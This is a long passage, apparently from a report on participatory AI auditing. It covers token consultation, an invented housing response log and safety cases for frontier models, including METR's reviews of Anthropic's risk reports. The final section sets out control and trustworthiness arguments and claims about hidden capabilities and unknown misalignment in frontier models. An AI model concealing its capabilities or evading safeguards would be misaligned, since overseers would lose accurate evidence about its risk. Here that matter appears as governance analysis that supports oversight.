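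| Leave it to specialists and question their reasoning | How many patients does the test need? Can both fairness measures hold? Could somebody tamper with the scores? | Everyone in the room could agree on an answer and still be wrong. |

Suppose that, in the long run, the tool misses 5 per cent of patients who need an interpreter and get worse. If there are 40 such patients in a year, there is about a 13 per cent chance that it will miss none of them. A panel or a hospital manager might see that perfect record as proof that the problem has gone away. A statistician would ask for more data, perhaps from several hospitals.

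Specialists and participants both need to be involved early. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends involving technical, legal and other expertise before the key decisions about an audit, because problems are harder to address once testing has begun. If the statistician arrives after the hospital has collected its data, she may find that nobody recorded which patients needed an interpreter. Participants would have told the hospital to record this.

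### Training, prepared tools and a chosen adviser

Training is the most familiar way to close the gap. In *Empowering end-users in co-designing AI*, Smith, Sadek and Mougenot developed cards that introduce 16 competencies in AI literacy and help people without technical training to generate ideas. Such general knowledge can make a first meeting less intimidating, but a panel also needs to practise on the kind of evidence it will see. In the search audit, participants got only a brief introduction to auditing, and Rezk and colleagues concluded that organisers cannot assume people already know how to audit. The hospital could spend an hour on an old test report with a known flaw, let the panel look for the flaw and then explain how a statistician would have found it.

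Training takes time that many participants don't have. Zhao and colleagues point out that teachers who want to check AI outputs often lack time and tools as well as training. Prepared tools, such as PHAWM's prompts and examples, shift some of the work to the people who design them, and one good set can serve many hospitals. But designers can't prepare a prompt for every question. A card or a tooltip will not help much if the supplier explains an unusual result with a technical argument the panel has never heard.

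A technical adviser can answer such questions as they arise. The evidence for letting participants choose the adviser is indirect. Swedish environmental groups with their own paid staff kept up a technical objection for years, but none of the AI studies above compared an adviser chosen by participants with one supplied by the developer. The main argument for letting participants choose is that they must rely on the adviser for things they cannot check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* defines an independent auditor as one who can reach a conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. An adviser whose next contract depends on the hospital would not meet that standard.

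The Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes an approach in which community members first identify an AI system that worries them, such as one used in hiring or policing, and auditors then work with them to understand it. In PHAWM's workbench, by contrast, the instigator has already chosen the system. Letting the community choose helps when no organisation wants to be audited, although an unwilling organisation may refuse access to its data.

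Good prompts and a short training session are probably enough for a single audit of a low-risk tool. A standing panel that reviews updates to a triage tool should have an adviser, even if only for a few days a year. Each new member will need training, while an adviser who stays can remember why the panel rejected a test two years earlier.

### When the helper steers the result

People who need help with measurement depend on whoever provides it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", who organise the involvement of users and affected people and make their contributions usable in machine-learning projects. The interviews showed how hard it is to fit messy contextual information into these projects. A broker who has to simplify that information can unintentionally change the result by keeping the parts that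 are easiest to count.

Help can be difficult to separate from steering. In the search audit, the facilitators' repeated prompts led participants to the altered biography, but also hinted that something was wrong with the list. Reporting that participants detected the manipulation would be misleading, but so would omitting that they could explain what was odd about the biography once they looked at it. An audit report should separate what people found before prompting from what they found afterwards, and give the wording of the prompts.

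Examples of metrics carry a similar risk. If the hospital's facilitator shows only examples based on average waiting times, patients may propose another average even though they are most concerned about the few people who wait all night. Participants should write down their concerns before they see any examples. The facilitator can then offer several metrics that would favour different patients, and explain who would do worse under each. With enough participants, the hospital could check for this influence by showing two groups different examples. If each group chooses metrics that resemble its own examples, the facilitator's examples have shaped the choices more than the patients' concerns have.

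An adviser chosen by the participants can also steer them. One who has campaigned against hospital AI may exaggerate a small error, and one who hopes to work for suppliers may play down a serious one. Advisers should declare such interests and say which parts of their advice are calculations and which are opinions. On an important point, the panel could ask a second specialist to check the calculation without seeing the first one's conclusion.

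Before the team runs a test, it should also ask the person who raised the concern whether a passing result would resolve the concern. Suppose a patient complained that nurses ignored him for five hours, and the specialist proposes to measure how often the tool updates each patient's score. The patient could point out that a new score every ten minutes would have made no difference, because nobody came to look at him. The team would then need to measure how long patients wait between visits from a nurse.

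## Telling real influence from token consultation

The hospital could time nurses' visits correctly, find that patients wait far too long and still launch its triage tool unchanged. The patient who complained would then have improved a test without influencing the decision to launch. A reader of the assurance case might not notice, because the hospital could show the same meetings, minutes and results as one that had listened. Research on AI companies suggests that outsiders seldom influence the decisions that matter most.

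### Whom companies involve, and when

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh compared what guidance on responsible AI expects from stakeholder involvement with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, leaving out companies' own guidance. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

In their guidance, 26 of the organisations recommend involving people to share decision-making power, and 22 to anticipate risks. Practitioners gave more commercial reasons. When asked about one system they had worked on, 58 per cent said they involved people to understand stakeholders' needs, 48 per cent to make the system easier to use, and only 11 per cent to give a say to the people it affected.

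Typical users took part in 58 per cent of the systems. Other affected people rarely did:

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected the group | Practitioners who involved the group | Involved the group, among those who said it was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |

Developers in the study rarely involved the public, whether or not they thought a system would affect it. They did so for 3 of the 37 systems they thought would affect the public and for 2 of the other 93. These counts, like the others in the last column, are calculated from percentages in the study's appendix. Kallina and colleagues found no significant difference and conclude that whether a system affected a group made no difference to whether developers involved it. That goes slightly too far, because a test on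 numbers this small could easily miss a real difference.

Outsiders mostly took part late, by trying prototypes (42 per cent of systems) or joining usability tests (41 per cent). Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement came late. None described working out a system's objectives with its users or other affected people, and only three had used outsiders' views to check objectives that managers had already set.

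These figures describe the respondents' systems and can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It has no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers had to rely on screening questions. Of all respondents, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year.

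The recruitment notices also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who favour it. Kallina and colleagues suggest that other practitioners might involve stakeholders even less. But the survey could have missed some involvement, since a junior developer may not know that a colleague in another department met a patients' group.

### Earlier studies and later additions

Two studies from 2023 had found similar patterns. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They distinguish four modes of participation, which resemble a shorter version of Arnstein's ladder:

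| Mode | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences, for example by ranking policies |
| Include | Discuss options that somebody else has defined |
| Collaborate | Help create the options |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome |

A project can use different modes of participation for different decisions. It might let a community choose its own representatives, for example, and then only consult them about the colour of a button.

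Most of the 80 projects fell under "consult". All of them let people shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, such as the data it used or the threshold for a decision. Eight involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose, and three involved community members throughout. None let participants rule out AI. Delgado and colleagues recognise that this last result is partly due to their method, because the sample consisted of AI projects. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI at the start, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system.

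In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked in industry, about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. Most could name participatory methods but had little experience of using them, even though many were already interested in the subject. Groves and colleagues therefore infer that the industry probably made little use of participatory methods. The interviewees most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public. However, the researchers had sent 47 personal invitations, and some of those who did not take part may have had confidential projects.

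*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, and includes only those with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in building or training the model. This looks more encouraging than the 2023 review, because people who help define a problem can question whether it needs AI at all. Since the catalogue leaves out projects where participants had no documented influence, it cannot show that the typical project has improved.

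*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, describes the obstacles in more detail. Companies have become more interested in asking users to help audit AI, but their staff don't know which procedures, approvals and safeguards they need. People who label training data sometimes notice that their instructions could introduce bias, but they have few ways to report it. None of this later work repeats the 2023 count, so it is unclear whether participants now have more power.

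### Why consultation stays token

Late timing is the easiest cause of token consultation to see, and a team can avoid it. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) describes research with Los Angeles County residents on a proposed AI tool for assessing wildfire risk. The researchers collected residents' views between December 2025 and mid-March 2026, when the tool existed only as sketches and sample outputs. Residents could raise concerns before anyone had built a model, but they couldn't say how a working tool would affect them.

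An early meeting achieves little if managers have already fixed the aim. Nearly all of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said that objectives came from their own management or a customer's. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that participants should therefore compare AI with alternatives that don't use it. If a consultation excludes such alternatives, people who oppose a system may object elsewhere. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists both formal engagement and resistance from employees and affected communities among the reasons an organisation may abandon an AI system.

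Even when the aim is open, acting on what people say may be expensive. Eight of the ten interviewees said their organisation's commercial interests could conflict with the results of involvement. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that managers cared about bad press. In Groves and colleagues' study, an interviewee whose company paid for participatory work recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

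Career pressures matter too. Seven of the ten interviewees said that the results could contradict what their managers or colleagues already believed, and one said that "people are managing egos and careers". Groves and colleagues heard that companies may not reward participatory work. An engineer who records a serious objection in an assurance case may delay the launch her promotion depends on. Academics face different pressures, such as having to publish quickly and fit projects into a single semester.

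Small budgets also lead teams to consult whoever is easiest to reach. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that in one project in Malawi the cost of meetings, including travel, translation and payments to participants, exceeded a typical AI development budget. Some teams save money by using substitutes for affected people. Delgado and colleagues describe companies that asked employees to speak for people of a similar background, and projects that trained a model to predict how participants would vote. One researcher found that many participants' priorities had changed by the end of such an exercise, so a model trained on their early answers would have been out of date.

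According to the OECD guest post, participation tends to happen early and end at launch, whereas Kallina and colleagues found that it came late. The two sources probably describe different kinds of project. A company may first invite outsiders when it has a prototype to test, while a humanitarian project may begin with community workshops and stop when its grant runs out. A reviewer should therefore check whether participation was missing early in the project or after launch.

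These interviews show how consultation becomes token, but they included too few people to establish which cause is most common. The causes need different remedies. More money would pay for interpreters and evening meetings, but it would not help residents if the city had already signed a contract for the model they came to discuss.

### The harm to participants and readers

Participants give up time and may also give away something valuable. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) discusses a grassroots project on machine translation for African languages, and warns that companies could use its shared data to build profitable products that bring the communities little benefit. On a smaller scale, if 15 residents each spend six hours on a city's housing model, the city receives 90 hours of work. If the city doesn't pay them, the exercise also favours people who can afford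 to take part.

People who see no result from being consulted may stop taking part. None of these studies measures this effect, but it would be a particular problem for an assurance case that relies on people to report new harms after launch. A resident whose first three comments got no reply has little reason to send a fourth, even about a dangerous fault.

Token consultation also misleads people who never took part. The OECD guest post warns that "We consulted the community" can be used to justify deploying a system that the community has no further control over. Birhane and colleagues give an example from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa made their rule look participatory by governing through local chiefs.

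Token consultation can leave readers of an assurance case worse informed than no consultation, because the record of a consultation can itself serve as evidence. If a city writes that residents helped to choose its fairness measure, a reader may accept the measure without asking who would lose under another one. The reader would know to ask this if the city had consulted nobody and said so.

### Can an open argument prevent ethics-washing?

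Ethics-washing means using the language of ethics to make a questionable project look responsible. Burr and Leslie accept that an organisation could misuse ethical assurance in this way. They call the obvious reply, that people can misuse almost any tool, unsatisfying.

Their better reply again relies on openness to expose an argument's weak points, so that critics can hold the organisation to account. The method also requires a documented link between actions and justifications throughout the project, which they say prevents ethics-washing.

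The public record on the Allegheny child-welfare tool allows a rough test of the first part, although the county did not write an assurance case. Pandey and Saxena found no record of families taking part, and nothing in the official documents to show that officials had received, considered or rejected the concerns that affected families had described to other researchers. Because the documents were public, outsiders could see the gap between the county's claim that engagement was a priority and its records. But their analysis appeared in October 2026, ten years after the county began using the tool, and publication alone did not oblige the county to reply.

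Outside scrutiny of an assurance case fails if nobody outside the organisation can read the case, and it is weak if readers can find a flaw but cannot force an answer. Suppose a hospital publishes its case and a charity points out that the tests left out patients who need an interpreter. If the hospital has no duty to respond, it can thank the charity and carry on. If its contract with a health authority requires a written answer before launch, launching without one would breach the contract.

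The risk to its reputation does not always make an organisation respond. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that five years of critical headlines about technology companies had not affected their share prices or revenue. Other interviewees saw little reason to publish their participatory work, partly because a company may regard its methods as intellectual property.

Most of the interviewees wanted regulation to encourage participation, although one expected companies to look for ways round it. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 17 per cent of systems for regulated industries involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 2 per cent of other systems. The survey found no clear difference between the two groups in how often they involved affected people. Regulation may therefore bring in more professional reviewers but not the people a system could harm.

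The second part of the reply is also too optimistic. A team that documents its work from the start will find it harder to invent a justification at the end, but it can still leave out inconvenient remarks. The records would then look complete to readers even though the strongest objection was missing. Participants can check for this if they keep their own copies of what they submitted.

### When modest consultation is enough

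Consulting people can improve a system even if it gives them no power over it. If eight nurses spend two hours with the triage tool and find that its alerts vanish too soon, the hospital can fix the fault before a patient is harmed. Kallina and colleagues judged that current industry practice helps developers to understand how people will use a system and to anticipate some risks, though mainly for commercially important groups. They judged that it does very little to share power.

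One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, for instance when it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful. Both can be right, since the nurses' two hours are worth having unless the hospital uses them as a reason not to meet patients.

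Birhane and colleagues add that improving a system's performance does not help the people it targets if the system's purpose is harmful. Refugees would gain nothing by helping to improve a tool that a government uses against them. The researchers also argue that company-run participation cannot replace democratic decisions on matters of major public concern.

Modest consultation is therefore reasonable when its purpose is broadly acceptable and the organiser is honest about the consultation's limits. In its assurance case, the hospital can cite the nurses' session as evidence that nurses notice the alerts, but not that patients accept how many emergencies the tool may miss.

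### An invented response log

A reviewer who wants to know whether participants had any influence can start with a response log, a record of each contribution, what the organisation did about it and why. Suppose the city with the housing model received 60 comments:

| Subject | Comments | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 24 | 22 | 92% |
| Data and evidence | 20 | 6 | 30% |
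| Thresholds and fairness | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Whether to use the system at all | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **60** | **29** | **48%** |

The city could truthfully announce that it accepted almost half of the comments, but it accepted only 7 of the 36 (19 per cent) that were not about wording. It was less likely to accept comments that could have changed more for applicants.

The overall rate is also easy to inflate. If the city asked residents to proofread a leaflet and accepted 37 of the 40 extra comments it received on wording, its overall rate would rise to 66 per cent without any change to its decisions about housing. Reviewers should therefore always ask for the rate by subject.

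Even the 19 per cent does not prove that the consultation was token, because rejected comments may be mistaken. Suppose an independent statistician finds that 10 of the 14 rejected comments on data relied on figures from another city. The city would then have accepted 6 of the 10 well-founded comments, which is a respectable record. If all 14 were sound, however, the log would be a reason to doubt the whole case.

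Counting comments also treats them all as equally important. The one accepted comment on fairness might be the proposal to help an equal share of the people in urgent need in each district, which led the city to move 20 places from one district to the other. That change could matter more to residents than all 22 changes of wording. The four comments against using the system are all requests for the same decision, so they amount to one refusal. The log should also show how many people supported each comment, since one of the four might have come from a tenants' association with 300 members.

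### Checking the log against other records

Next, the reviewer needs to read the entries. These four come from the same invented log. In this example, the city signed its contract with the model's supplier on 10 December.

| Date and comment | City's response | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January: "Nobody knows what 'dependants' means." | Accepted. The form now says "people who rely on you". | Did applicants find the new wording clearer? |
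| 14 January: "People sleeping in cars can't fill in an address." | Accepted. Outreach workers will search both districts by 1 March. | Did they search, and did the figures change? |
| 21 January: "Give families with babies priority over everyone else." | Rejected. Some single applicants face greater danger, and caseworkers already consider a baby's needs. | Do caseworkers' records support this? |
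| 21 January: "Hire more caseworkers and drop the model." | Rejected. Outside the scope of the consultation. | Who set the scope, and when? |

The third entry gives a better reason than the fourth. Residents can dispute it because it refers to facts and to a judgement about need, while the fourth contains nothing they could dispute. A reviewer could count how many rejections address the comment and how many only cite policy, scope or lack of time.

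**Timing** shows whether a comment could have had any effect. The suggestion to hire caseworkers came six weeks after the city signed the contract, so the answer would probably have been the same whatever the residents said. The city should give the date each decision became final. It should also keep a dated copy of its plans from before the consultation, because a change it had already planned is not a sign of influence, even if a resident later suggested it.

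**Disclosure** covers what the city told participants beforehand and what it told everyone else afterwards. Residents who never saw the error rates for each district could hardly comment on them, so a shortage of comments on fairness might reflect missing information rather than satisfaction. The published log should include rejected comments, and the reviewer should ask a few participants whether anything is missing, because leaving out the hardest comments would inflate the acceptance rate.

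"Accepted" may also mean only that somebody has promised a change. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would link each contribution to the change it caused and to a test that the organisation can repeat on later versions. It responds to four participatory AI projects in urban planning whose records mostly described participation in general terms and seldom connected a particular comment to a change. Mushkani has checked the ledger's format but has not yet tested it in a working deployment.

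The city could use the same idea without special software. After each update to the model, the city would recalculate the share of people in urgent need who get a place in each district. If that share was 70 per cent in both districts after the consultation and has since fallen to 55 per cent in one, the accepted comment has lost its effect, even though it is still marked "accepted" in the log.

A change can also be real but small. *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), reports on an image generator for designing public spaces that was adjusted using preferences gathered in work with 30 community organisations in Montreal. Residents then compared its pictures with those from the original version. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The preferences influenced the generator in the intended direction,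 but residents had no preference in more than half of the comparisons. A log that recorded only "preferences incorporated" would not show how small the improvement was.

Finally, residents need a **route of appeal** to someone outside the project team who can reopen a decision. The reviewer should check how many people appealed, how long they waited and whether any appeal changed the outcome. If nobody appealed, residents may have been satisfied or may not have known they could appeal. The person who hears appeals must also be able to question the scope of the consultation. Otherwise the city could reject every objection to the model as out of scope, and each appeal would fail for the same reason.

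## Safety cases for the most capable AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can list the people one of them affects, as a city can list the people who apply for emergency housing. The same model may write software for a bank, tutor a child and answer a chemist's questions, and people who have never used it may suffer if it helps someone mount a cyberattack. A search method that works for a hospital tool would identify almost everyone as affected by a frontier model.

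Open-ended use also makes it hard to know which harms the safety case should cover. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers keep much of the evidence secret, and outsiders have little time to examine the rest. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before giving its assessment, and published a summary on 1 September. By late September Anthropic had documented another model, Opus 5.5, according to the dates in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so a panel that met every three months could miss a model entirely.

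### What a frontier safety case argues

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four components and sketch an example of each:

| Component | Example, simplified |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. |
| Objective | The chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people stays below one in ten million a year. |
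| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event. |
| Evidence | Test results, expert advice on which capabilities are too dangerous, and a report by outside testers. |

The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people who decide on release, such as the company's directors or a regulator. The public has no role in this process, although Buhl and colleagues list public input as one way to justify the choice of dangerous capabilities.

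The argument in the table is an inability argument. Developers can also argue that safeguards would prevent harm (control), that the model reliably avoids causing harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on inability, and later cases to need the other three arguments as models became more capable. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for supporting those three arguments.

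The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several arguments. Misalignment means AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The chapter's contents list includes claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm. These correspond roughly to arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control. A reader who wants to challenge the conclusion therefore has to understand three kinds of evidence.

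Buhl and colleagues recommended that developers begin producing safety cases and share them with governments and, in redacted form, with the public. They recognised that outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a regulator has properly reviewed a long, technical and partly secret case. Regulators could help by publishing their review guidance and explaining individual decisions.

### What developers promise and publish

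Most developers' public commitments appear in safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage the risks of all its frontier models. A safety case applies to one system and also has to explain why following the framework keeps risk acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, including whether companies consult the public or regulators about acceptable risk. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was not due to unsolved technical problems.

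Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which leaves the public with nothing definite to accept or reject. Vague terms also make it harder to notice when a company relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification.

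The scores measure written commitments, so a company that consults people without promising to may get no credit. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI and based their criteria on a framework whose lead author was on their team. A developer might reasonably dispute the weights but would still have to explain what it means by "acceptable".

Anthropic has since changed its framework. Its August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redaction and review. Cotra (2026) describes the July version of the research threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model development programme crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. This is much more specific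 than "severe", although "expects" and "plausibly" still require judgement. The threshold measures the speed of progress, so it does not settle how much danger the public should accept in return.

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its ratings for two of four threats but rated none above "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes two things Anthropic disclosed that outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves: an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against biological weapons and an unreleased model that the company did not plan to sell. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the report a moderately positive sign because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming information.

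The outsiders whom developers consult on these risks are mostly specialists. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The British government stated in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that its AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Anthropic's misalignment chapter has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment, but the chapter's table of contents lists no review by members of the public.

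### What METR could see and say

Expert reviewers can correct a safety argument in ways that a lay panel probably could not. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey's size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. It also found an error in the survey data, where Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but considered the evidence in the report inadequate.

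METR's later work for Anthropic took place under quite different conditions:

| Subject and date | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of model access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment in the August report, October | The internal report only | Could veto publication or redact, but did neither |
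| Automated research in the August report, November | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

The middle row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. A reader who sees "reviewed by METR" on all three would not know how much the access varied.

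In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that report. The public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. The public wording was therefore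 defensible as a best estimate, but it left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the true figure was above or below two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, covers the following months. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

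METR had more evidence than the benchmarks, including training data and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore learned the conclusion, its uncertainty and where evidence was missing, but they could not check why METR favoured a figure near two when the public benchmarks alone were consistent with a much lower one.

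The review nonetheless gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold. Cotra notes that earlier the same week, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's access still depended on Anthropic's consent. Brinsa notes that the company could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. By contrast, Swedish environmental groups could press their objection to the copper canisters in court whether or not the nuclear industry cooperated, and reviewers who rely on voluntary access have no equivalent right.

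### Parliament's request for the evidence

An elected body has also tried to see what Anthropic redacted from METR's report. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company for an unredacted copy. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

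Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a committee could still read it in confidence.

Byrne is right to distinguish publishing information from showing it to a committee in private. A rival developer would learn much more from a published account of how Anthropic trains its models than from a document that a few members of Parliament read in a closed room. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that the committee could interpret training data without help, but these concerns justify strict handling rules and a technical adviser rather than a complete refusal. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

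### What the public could decide

Even with the full report, members of Parliament would be poorly placed to recalculate METR's estimate, but they would be better placed to decide how much risk the country should accept. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they identify and analyse particular risks, and apply those criteria later. People who join only when a company is deciding whether to release a model are therefore too late to help set the criteria. Ziosi and colleagues leave consultation out of their review to keep its scope manageable, so they do not examine how the public might help to set them.

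The components of a safety case offer a way to divide the work:

| Component | For the public or its representatives | For specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Should everyone have access, or only approved users? | Can the developer enforce that limit? |
| Objective | How much risk is acceptable, for what benefit and borne by whom? | How large is the risk, and how uncertain is the estimate? |
| Argument | Who should bear the cost if the argument proves wrong? | Do the claims, if true, establish the objective? |
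| Evidence | How sure should a developer be before release? | Does a test show that a dangerous capability is absent? |

Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a risk limit of one in ten million a year. If 50 models each came just under that limit and their risks added up, the combined chance would be about one in 200,000 a year, so somebody has to decide whether the limit should apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. The limit also treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills a million. Both are value judgements, like the choice of a fairness measure.

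The public would struggle far more with the evidence. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 attempts. Even if the attempts are independent and representative, its true success rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Better tools might raise that rate after release. No one could confirm the limit of one in ten million by waiting, because that would take about 30 million model-years without a disaster. Specialists therefore have to argue indirectly from tests, safeguards and knowledge of how people might cause harm.

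The two columns of the table depend on each other. Someone who would accept a risk of one in ten million might reject it if specialists could say only that it was between one in ten million and one in a thousand. The public therefore needs to know the range before it sets a limit, and should also decide what a developer must do when the range is very wide.

### Citizens' panels, elected bodies and regulators

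Developers profit from releasing a model, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who received none of the profit. This conflict of interest is a strong reason for someone else to set the limit, though developers may object that they understand their models best and would lose sales if they held back a safe one.

A citizens' panel could bring together perhaps 100 randomly selected people for several weekends. They would have time to question specialists and would not be seeking re-election or selling a model. They could also consider people the market overlooks, such as those who would bear the risk but cannot afford the product. But nobody would have elected them, and whoever wrote their briefing could steer them. A British panel would also have no mandate from people in Kenya or Brazil, whom the same model could harm.

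An elected body has a mandate, can make its decision law and can be voted out if voters disagree. But its members may want their own country's companies to win, or avoid a subject that brings few votes. By September, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had publicly asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). In early December, it was still asking for evidence about one company.

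A regulator can employ specialists, read confidential material and review one model after another. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence, and regulators usually set the objectives a case must meet. However, Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing safety cases takes subjective judgement, which leaves room for undue favours, and that regulators may come to depend on the industry for information. Officials also have a weaker claim than elected representatives to decide how much risk a population should accept.

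A citizens' panel could recommend limits and publish its reasons. The legislature would then adopt the limits or explain why not, and a regulator would apply them to each model with specialist help. The panel's 100 members would not have to meet every few weeks. They could meet again each year, or sooner if a developer crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's. This arrangement is untested for frontier AI. The legislature could still ignore the panel, though a requirement to answer it publicly would make that visible.

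National limits also leave people exposed to models from countries that set none. In its December answer, the British government mentioned the prime minister's call for international agreement on four guardrails and promised details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Such standards could help specialists in different countries test models in the same way. Governments would still have to agree on how much risk a developer in one country may impose on people in another.
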